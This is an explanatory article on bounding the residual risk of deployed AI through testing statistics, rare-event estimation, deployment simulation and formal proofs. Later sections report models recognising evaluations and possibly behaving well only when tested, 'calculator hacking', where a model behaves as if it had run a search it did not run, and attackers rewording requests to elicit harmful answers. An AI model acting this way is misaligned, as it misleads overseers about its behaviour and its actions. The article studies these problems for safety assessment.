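# Residual-risk bounds and risk-benefit analysis in decisions to deploy AI

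## What a residual-risk bound is and how it is used to justify deployment

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. A residual-risk bound is a claim that the probability or expected size of some harm is no higher than a given figure, stated together with the confidence and assumptions behind that figure. Regulators of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants have worked with limits on risk for decades. Such limits are also needed for AI because nobody can show that an AI system will never cause harm. Testers cannot try every input, some users attack the system on purpose, and safeguards have gaps. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), gives the typical example of a filter trained on past attacks, which may not recognise a new one.

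Deploying an AI system therefore means accepting some risk, and safety engineers call the person responsible for accepting it the risk owner. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the owner either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. An owner who relies on a bound justifies deployment by putting an upper limit on the residual risk, comparing that limit with the level society accepts, and then weighing the risk against the benefits.

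### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a chatbot's knowledge of toxic chemicals or the weight of a delivery robot. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, euros, hours of outage or another unit. Probability is how likely the harm is to happen, and exposure is how many people or decisions the hazard could affect, and how often. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical standards, defines it this way, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses nearly the same wording.

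Not everyone uses these terms so strictly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI writing often treats "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable, and OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, publishes a lexicon so that its own staff use such words consistently. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that some standards for managing organisations, unlike the AI Act, count good outcomes as part of risk. Counting only harm as risk suits deployment decisions better because it keeps the benefits out of the bound. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, where benefits are considered when someone chooses how much risk to accept.

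Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed evaluation method that nobody has yet tested in practice, splits it into factors that call for different kinds of evidence. For one kind of failure, and with the vertical bar read as "given",

$$E[\text{loss}] = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm}].$$

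Suppose a customer-service agent approves a wrong refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Checks outside the model catch 95% of wrong refunds, and each one they miss costs €200 on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × €200, or one cent per conversation, which is €10,000 over a million conversations. Without the checks it would be €200,000. The larger figure corresponds roughly to what Srivastava calls inherent risk, the potential for harm before controls are taken into account, and the smaller one is the residual risk. The residual risk estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the checks catch 95% of wrong refunds. Srivastava also requires evaluators to either record an upper bound on residual risk or state that they have none, so that a missing estimate is not mistaken for zero risk.

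The formula covers only harm from failures. A system can also hurt people when it works as its designers intended or when someone misuses it, and each of these kinds of harm needs its own estimate.

Expected harm is also an average, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, though few people would treat the two alike. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call it a blind spot that an extremely severe harm can be rated "minimal risk" if its probability is small enough. For severe or irreversible harms, Srivastava wants a separate stress scenario with no probability attached, used only to test whether the system and the organisation running it could withstand the event.

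### What each step must supply

A usable bound is stated for a specific harm, unit of use and system, at a specific confidence level. The system is easy to neglect. A company deploys a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, so a bound from tests of the bare model does not apply to the same model once it can move money. A bound may also no longer hold after the company changes any of these parts.

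The comparison needs an accepted level of risk in the same unit, set before the results come in. Otherwise, as Koessler and colleagues warn, a company that wants to launch can persuade itself to accept whatever level its product happens to meet. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the system again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this loop as standard practice in risk management, with the deployment halted or the system recalled if the risk stays too high.

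*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a worked example in which an organisation accepts a new system by comparing only two numbers. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The system's estimated risk score is 0.18, which is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example attaches no event or unit to the score, and it compares the threshold with an estimate, where a cautious assessor would use an upper limit. If the uncertainty around 0.18 reached up to 0.30, the same evidence would no longer support the same decision.

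Weighing a system's risks against its benefits requires knowing what the system is good for, who gains from it, and what further safeguards would cost. Under the AI Act, whether a system is allowed can depend on its purpose. The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, allows the same technology for medical or safety reasons.

Koessler and colleagues would instead weigh harms against benefits when setting the threshold. At the same stage, they would decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty in all of these quantities. A system under the threshold would then already have had its benefits counted. This approach is tidy, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a system passed because it is safe or because it is useful.

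### Measured rates, confidence limits and credences

People use "the risk" to mean at least three different numbers. Suppose testers run 299 independent trials that resemble real use and see no failures. The measured failure rate is zero, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials would be at most 0.99^299, which is just under 5%.

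The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, limits computed this way would be correct at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of failing less than once in a hundred uses. That probability would depend on what else people know about the system. Srivastava writes that "a bound is not a measurement", and the true rate may lie far below the limit.

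A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. That figure is a credence. In a table it would look as reliable as a 0.01% failure rate measured in repeated trials, but it is a judgement about something that has not happened and is not based on such trials. Tests of the model's knowledge of biology may inform the judgement, but two careful experts can still disagree about it without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

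This rests on a distinction between chance variation, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Repeatedly throwing a loaded die helps someone learn how it is loaded, but even someone who knows the loading exactly cannot predict the next throw. For AI, Gasiola and colleagues attribute the lack of knowledge to measurements that cost too much, such as analyzing billions of user logs or tracking harms far downstream, and to events that nobody can repeat.

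They also show that the risk estimate depends heavily on how an assessor handles that ignorance. An assessor who treats the observed frequency as the probability gives an event that has never occurred a probability of zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and updates it on evidence, gives it a probability above zero. A cautious assessor can use the upper confidence limit, and one who wants to avoid needless regulation can use the lower. Gasiola and colleagues are particularly worried about assessors relying on observed frequencies, because this rewards a company for collecting little data. Using the upper limit reverses that incentive, because a company that tests less has to report a higher limit. By Srivastava's figures, 29 trials without the event only bring the upper limit down to 10%.

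### Choosing the event and the unit

To interpret a probability, we need to know which event it refers to and what unit it is measured over, such as a message or a year. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious harm once in every billion messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of research on OpenAI's chatbot, reports more than 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. At that volume, the harm would occur two or three times a day, or about 900 times a year. The traffic figure is also old. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported that higher user count in July 2026.

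The one-in-a-billion rate is invented, but the arithmetic holds for any real one. Assuming that harms occur independently and fall on the person who sent the message, the same system has all of these risks at once:

| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| A given message causes serious harm | 1 in a billion |
| An average user comes to harm within a year | about 1.3 in a million |
| At least one user comes to harm on a given day | about 92% |
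| At least one user comes to harm within a year | practically certain |
| Expected number of harms in a year | about 900 |

Uncertainty about the true rate matters much more at this scale than chance variation, which would typically move the yearly count by only about 30 from its average. No ordinary test could distinguish a rate of three in a billion from one in a billion, yet the higher rate would triple the expected count to about 2,700.

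Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act sorts systems by their level of risk but does not specify which event's probability to measure. Most systems look low-risk if the event is harm from one particular interaction, but the same system can look high-risk if the event is harm from any interaction during the year, because the probability accumulates across users and over time. Small harms also add up. A single social media post may affect a reader's mental health only slightly, but the effect of thousands may be serious. Since the Act leaves part of the assessment to the companies that build or use the systems, a company can pick the definition that brings lighter duties, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". They suggest requiring estimates under several definitions and do not propose a single correct one.

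That seems right, partly because the choice of unit can also mislead in the other direction. Almost anything that a billion people use will injure some of them, so 900 harms a year is not damning until one knows how much the other 900 billion or so messages helped the people who sent them. Anyone weighing harms against benefits has to count both over the same unit. Accepted risk levels also have their own units. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation limits per flight-hour and British nuclear limits per plant-year, and converting either into a limit per message requires further assumptions.

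A residual-risk bound also needs a specified baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, regardless of what other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models, and it can be negative if the system replaces something more dangerous.

### What makes a residual risk acceptable

Even a well-specified bound does not settle whether people should accept the risk it allows. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) address this question for robots that keep learning after deployment. They argue that nobody can fully align such a robot with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, values change, and engineers cannot encode every exception. They therefore expect incidents to keep happening, and they compare the problem to designing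 a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height of the fall, softens the ground and removes sharp edges.

In their view, even an unavoidable risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. The limits on harm must be credible, and they must take into account likelihood, severity, how many people the system exposes, how vulnerable those people are, whether the damage can be undone, and whether small risks accumulate. Expected harm alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair.

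Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. A system may endanger very few people and still be unfair if all of them are its operator's own workers. Commercial success doesn't prove that a risk is justified, since people may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Judgements about risk also have to be revised as conditions change. In the playground example, hotter summers now lead to burns on equipment that used to be safe. Van Lier and colleagues would therefore introduce robots into organisations before private homes, with a panel of experts and affected people able to approve a use, refuse it or send the robot back for more work.

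These conditions cover matters that a bound leaves out, above all how the risk is distributed. They contain no numbers, however, and the panel has to decide what counts as a "credible" limit. The paper leaves systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to future work. Extending the conditions to these systems will not be simple, because introducing a system gradually, with room for correction, works only if people can recover from the first serious incident. Where they might not be able to, reassessment comes too late, and the decision depends on how credibly anyone can limit the harm in advance.

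## Bounds from testing, and estimates of failures too rare to observe

The most direct way to bound a failure rate is to run many tests and count the failures. Let p be the true chance of failure in one test. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

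$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why 299 clean trials gave a limit of 1%, and why a limit of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. Testers who want 99% confidence replace the 3 with 4.6.

A test with one failure still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a higher one than a test with none. The limit is the failure rate at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%. If λ is the expected number of failures, np, the condition is roughly e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 4.7. For two failures, the same calculation gives λ ≈ 6.3.

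| Failures seen in n tests | Upper 95% limit | Tests needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

These limits hold only if the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose a team plans three million tests, sees one failure, and continues to 4.7 million in the hope of seeing no more. That gives the team two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million would pass about 7.6% of the time, so the team's confidence level is about 92%, not 95%. Patching the fault and resuming the count is also invalid, because the earlier tests were run on the unpatched system.

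A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, three million tests will produce no failures only 22% of the time. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, they will produce none 74% of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a system with a true failure rate well below the bound that the developer will report.

A large test set can provide less evidence than its size suggests. Three million prompts made by filling in 3,000 templates may carry little more information than 3,000 tests, because a model that handles a template safely once will usually do so again. Imperfect grading also raises the limit on the failure rate that a clean run of n tests supports, from 3/n to 6/n if the person or program checking the answers catches only half of the failures.

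### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate, as the rule of three requires, shows that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven on that scale, but in service rather than in tests before deployment. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that much precision requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

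Aviation has a far stricter limit, usually one catastrophic failure of a flight-critical function per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this case for flight software and also argued that having two teams write the same program separately doesn't avoid the problem. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the failures are independent at that level takes as much testing as showing directly that the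 failure rate is low enough.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, including experience with earlier products and the quality of the development process. They concluded that none of it could support claims at this level. They also concluded that an assessor who updates a prior belief after seeing failure-free operation learns little about periods much longer than the one observed.

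According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers compensate for the limits of testing critical systems, such as aircraft, by understanding almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI, because training produces the system's behaviour by experiment and leaves its inner workings opaque. They think testing alone is enough only for everyday risks.

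To bound a chatbot's failure rate at one in a billion, a developer would have to produce three billion realistic test messages and grade the answers. That is little more than a day of ChatGPT traffic at the mid-2025 rate, but even a grader that raised a false alarm only once in a million answers would raise 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one before concluding that the test found no failures. A bound of one in a million is feasible for short conversations, but one in a billion would need a grader more reliable than any system it is likely to grade. Testing would cost even more for agents that work for hours on a task.

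### A proposed certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical testing as the basis for permission to deploy AI. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar rules require safety without specifying how much failure is acceptable or how to measure it.

In their first stage, a public authority fixes two things. One is δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure. The other is ε, the range of disturbances that the system has to withstand, such as glare or noise in a camera image. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in return for mobility, and they insist that the authority publish it before any testing starts. In the second stage the developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA, which need only the system's outputs:

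1. Draw a random set of inputs from one category, for example images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each image, within ε, and run them through the network.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard transformation and check again.
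5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold. This gives a failure probability for that image.
6. Average the probabilities over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the total is at most δ. It must be retested after an update or a change in where it operates.

The method uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of failures that nobody saw, and the curve is also the most doubtful part of the method. Levy and Perl report that on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA came within 1% of the exactly calculated figure in under 16 minutes. On language models with random typing errors in their input, the scores often failed the test for normality, yet the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points (94.44% against a true 94.61%). Levy and Perl find this encouraging,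 though they would not issue a certificate unless the scores were normally distributed. But a curve can fit most of the data very well and still be badly wrong in the tail, and this comparison is between robustness scores of around 94%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

The margin for sampling error creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n values between 0 and 1 is likely to lie below the true average:

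$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where α is one minus the confidence level. Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system with a δ of one in a billion, and elsewhere they suggest 99% confidence for that target. Even if every image gave a failure probability of zero, the margin alone would exceed δ until the developer had sampled about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Plain counting would need 4.6 billion clean tests. Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of n, whereas the rule of three shrinks with n itself, so it is a poor tool for very small probabilities. Levy and Perl do acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, and they list tighter methods as future work.

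The braking example contains no measured data. It takes its δ from aviation, where the unit is an operating hour, while RoMA calculates a probability per disturbed image. Converting between them requires knowing how many images the car processes and how their errors combine. Because gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, the score excludes pedestrians that the network misses in perfect conditions.

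The first stage of the proposal seems more useful than the second. Publishing δ and ε in advance stops a developer from choosing a standard that its product already meets, and any sound statistical test could then replace RoMA. However, a different test would not extend the certificate to deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

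### Setting the cut-off of a safeguard

Some safeguards come with an adjustable cut-off, and there a developer can choose the error rate instead of merely measuring it. A classifier that screens conversations for dangerous requests gives each one a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, supply a rule for that decision. The developer collects n labelled examples and picks the most permissive cut-off λ that satisfies

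$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here R̂(λ) is the average loss on the examples, B is the largest possible loss from a single case, and α is now the error rate the developer will accept. The second term allows for the largest possible loss on the next case. The rule works for any classifier, good or bad, provided that a stricter cut-off never increases the loss and new cases come from the same source as the examples.

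Suppose the classifier should miss no more than 1% of dangerous conversations, and the developer has 999 labelled examples of them. The rule reduces to (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the developer may relax the cut-off until the classifier misses nine of the examples. A poor classifier will meet the same target by blocking many harmless conversations.

This guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence limit. It holds on average over all the sets of examples that the developer might have collected, and an unlucky set can leave the true miss rate above 1%. To hold misses to one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 labelled examples of dangerous conversations, and few developers will have that many. The rule also controls only how often the safeguard lets a dangerous conversation through. The expected loss depends as well on how often such conversations occur and how much harm follows.

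### Forecasting from the worst test results

Counting passes and failures discards information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An evaluator who asks each question once would miss almost all of these failures.

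*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these hidden differences between requests to predict failures that have not happened yet. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a bigger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

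The forecast starts with the elicitation probability p of each test query, which becomes a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They then extend the line until the share is one in n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst query. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n.

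Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 6 in a million, so that −ln p is 12, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1.2 in 10,000, so that −ln p is 9. Going from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000 multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Two more tenfold steps, with the same factor each time, bring it to about 5.1. The worst of 100,000 queries should then succeed about once in 160 attempts, although no query in a test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

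To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, testing two Claude models and their base models. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, was clearly less accurate.

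The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The errors were still below 0.02 in absolute terms because almost all of the probabilities were tiny.

Errors were smaller in more realistic tests. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce that piece in more than half of its answers. In another, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, to see whether any version would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose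 power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average absolute error was 0.05.

Still, the method gives a best guess with no confidence level, so its result is a forecast rather than a bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, while an upper 95% limit may be too low at most 5% of the time. Anyone using the method for a deployment decision would therefore have to add a margin, and the occasional huge errors make it hard to choose its size. The tests also covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

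### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Another approach is to make the failure happen more often in testing, and then work out how rare it would have been otherwise. Importance sampling does this by drawing samples from a different distribution, q, under which the failure is common, and weighting each sample by how likely it would have been under the real distribution, p:

$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\right].$$

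If a failing answer has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in two under an altered copy, it will appear about 500 times in 1,000 samples from the copy. Each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, so it counts as two millionths of a failure, and the average over the 1,000 samples is about one in a million. Direct sampling would probably need millions of answers to produce this estimate.

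In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem for language models and built the first benchmark. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, and asked how often random inputs from a given source would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found them by running the models on more than four billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling outperformed both direct sampling and an approach that fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it.

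This result now looks weaker. Wu and Hilton's methods often returned an estimate of zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's output in a way that required knowing the true answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros and found that importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest events, because its search never found an input that triggered them. This error is especially serious when setting a risk bound, because a risk that the search missed is treated as zero.

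Parulekar and Liu's method works towards the failure in stages. It keeps the samples that came closest to failing, makes varied copies of them, keeps the closest again, and multiplies together the fractions that survived each stage. If one sample in ten survives each of five stages, and 30% of the final group are failures, the estimate is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million. This method beat the extrapolation method from the original benchmark on most measures that penalise overestimates and underestimates equally. The extrapolation method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, so a cautious regulator might well prefer it even though it is less accurate. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest failures, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in the four billion runs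 that Wu and Hilton used.

In later work on larger models, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of a model by activation steering, which adds a direction associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activity. They then use the copy for importance sampling. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They could check the results only against 10,000 direct samples per request, so estimates much smaller than one in 10,000 have no independent confirmation. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The estimate will miss any kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives but the altered copy never does.

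The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does not need the model's weights. It turns random numbers into prompts using a separate open model, sends the prompts to the model under test, and then uses the same kind of staged search for increasingly severe behaviour. It produced an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations and worked on commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far it covers only runaway output, meaning answers that go on far too long or, in the open models, repeat themselves endlessly. The prompts are strings of words chosen by a geometric rule and are quite unlike anything a customer would type, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a standard way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

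That qualification applies beyond their paper. Better sampling has made it possible to measure very small probabilities of failure, but only for inputs drawn from a chosen source. A developer deciding whether to deploy needs to know the probability of failure in real use.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The best evidence on this gap comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

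The forecasts were good by the standards of the field. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, and when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates hardly changed.

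Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated one failure, "calculator hacking", which is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A confidence limit would not have helped much. If the forecast had come from two failures in 100,000 replies, the upper 95% limit would have been 6.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the true rate, and a larger sample would have brought the limit closer to the mistaken forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product, and estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

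This was close to an ideal case, because OpenAI had its own recent traffic, the same kind of product and a model from the same family. Outsiders have to use public collections of older conversations, and when Williams and colleagues tried one from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Simulations with either kind of data are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

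**The way people use a model changes over time.** People find new uses for it, developers connect it to new tools, and news events change what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of one model than between a model and its successor, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of that variation. A bound calculated from last spring's conversations therefore applies only to how people used the model then. A new ability, such as permission to spend money, can create failures that could not have appeared in earlier conversations.

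The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker looks for the worst one and shares it. Angell and colleagues show that this can take little effort. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to deceive the target model. For one question about how to demean someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Attackers can also repeat a request. One that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

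An average rate over ordinary users offers little reassurance about a determined attacker. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model, and Levy and Perl do not consider attackers. A developer could estimate the success rate of one known method of attack, but nobody can randomly sample methods that have not been invented yet.

**Models can recognise tests.** Random sampling from real traffic would not solve this problem if the model could tell that the traffic was part of an experiment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as an evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as evaluations, often because of obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations. In alignment evaluations, which look for deception and similar behaviour, the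 model explicitly mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use.

A model that mentions a test might not behave differently because of it. But a clean test counts as evidence under the rule of three only on the assumption that the model would have behaved the same in use.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, and that it suspects this in 90% of three million tests. Only the other 300,000 tests are then evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use. The upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and if the model recognises every test, the tests provide no upper limit. Such a model could produce the same clean test record as one that behaves well everywhere.

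Evaluators may also be unable to measure the problem. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Graders rely on some of the same properties, since they often detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning. Every failure that a grader misses makes the calculated limit too low.

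Simulating deployment gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real ones. Agents are harder to test this way because the test must imitate the files and outside services they use. When Williams and colleagues had another model invent the responses of these tools, a judge mistook the simulation for real deployment only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original code, past tool responses and other context raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. But even a perfect copy of past traffic contains only the opportunities that earlier models had. A model that would misbehave only when given much greater power than its predecessors might pass every such test without any deception.

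## Bounds from mathematical models and run-time checks

Tests give evidence only about situations like the ones tested, but a proof can also cover untested situations if someone has described them mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to supply guarantees of this kind. It compares today's AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade only after engineers developed a better theory of structures.

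### Proving a limit for a small system

One proposed design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the possible results of an action the AI might take in the current situation, with probabilities where available. The specification defines which results are acceptable and sets the highest tolerable probability of an unacceptable one. The verifier uses the world model either to prove that the AI system meets the specification or to put an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

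Suppose a drone has to stay within 10 metres of its assigned height. Each second the controller halves the height error e, and then turbulence shifts the drone by a random amount w, so the new error is e/2 + w. According to the world model, w averages zero whatever happened before, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of straying 10 metres or more within a minute.

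The verifier needs a certificate, a formula that is easy to check and that implies the limit. Here the score V = e²/100 will do. It is zero at the assigned height and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. One second later its average value is

$$E[V_{\text{next}}] = \frac{e^2/4 + 0.01}{100} \le V + 0.0001.$$

The score therefore rises by at most 0.0001 per second on average. By a standard theorem, the chance that such a score reaches 1 within n seconds is at most its starting value plus 0.0001n. For a drone that starts at the right height, the limit for one minute is 0.6%, so the drone passes. Testers would need 500 one-minute flights without a failure to support the same limit by the rule of three.

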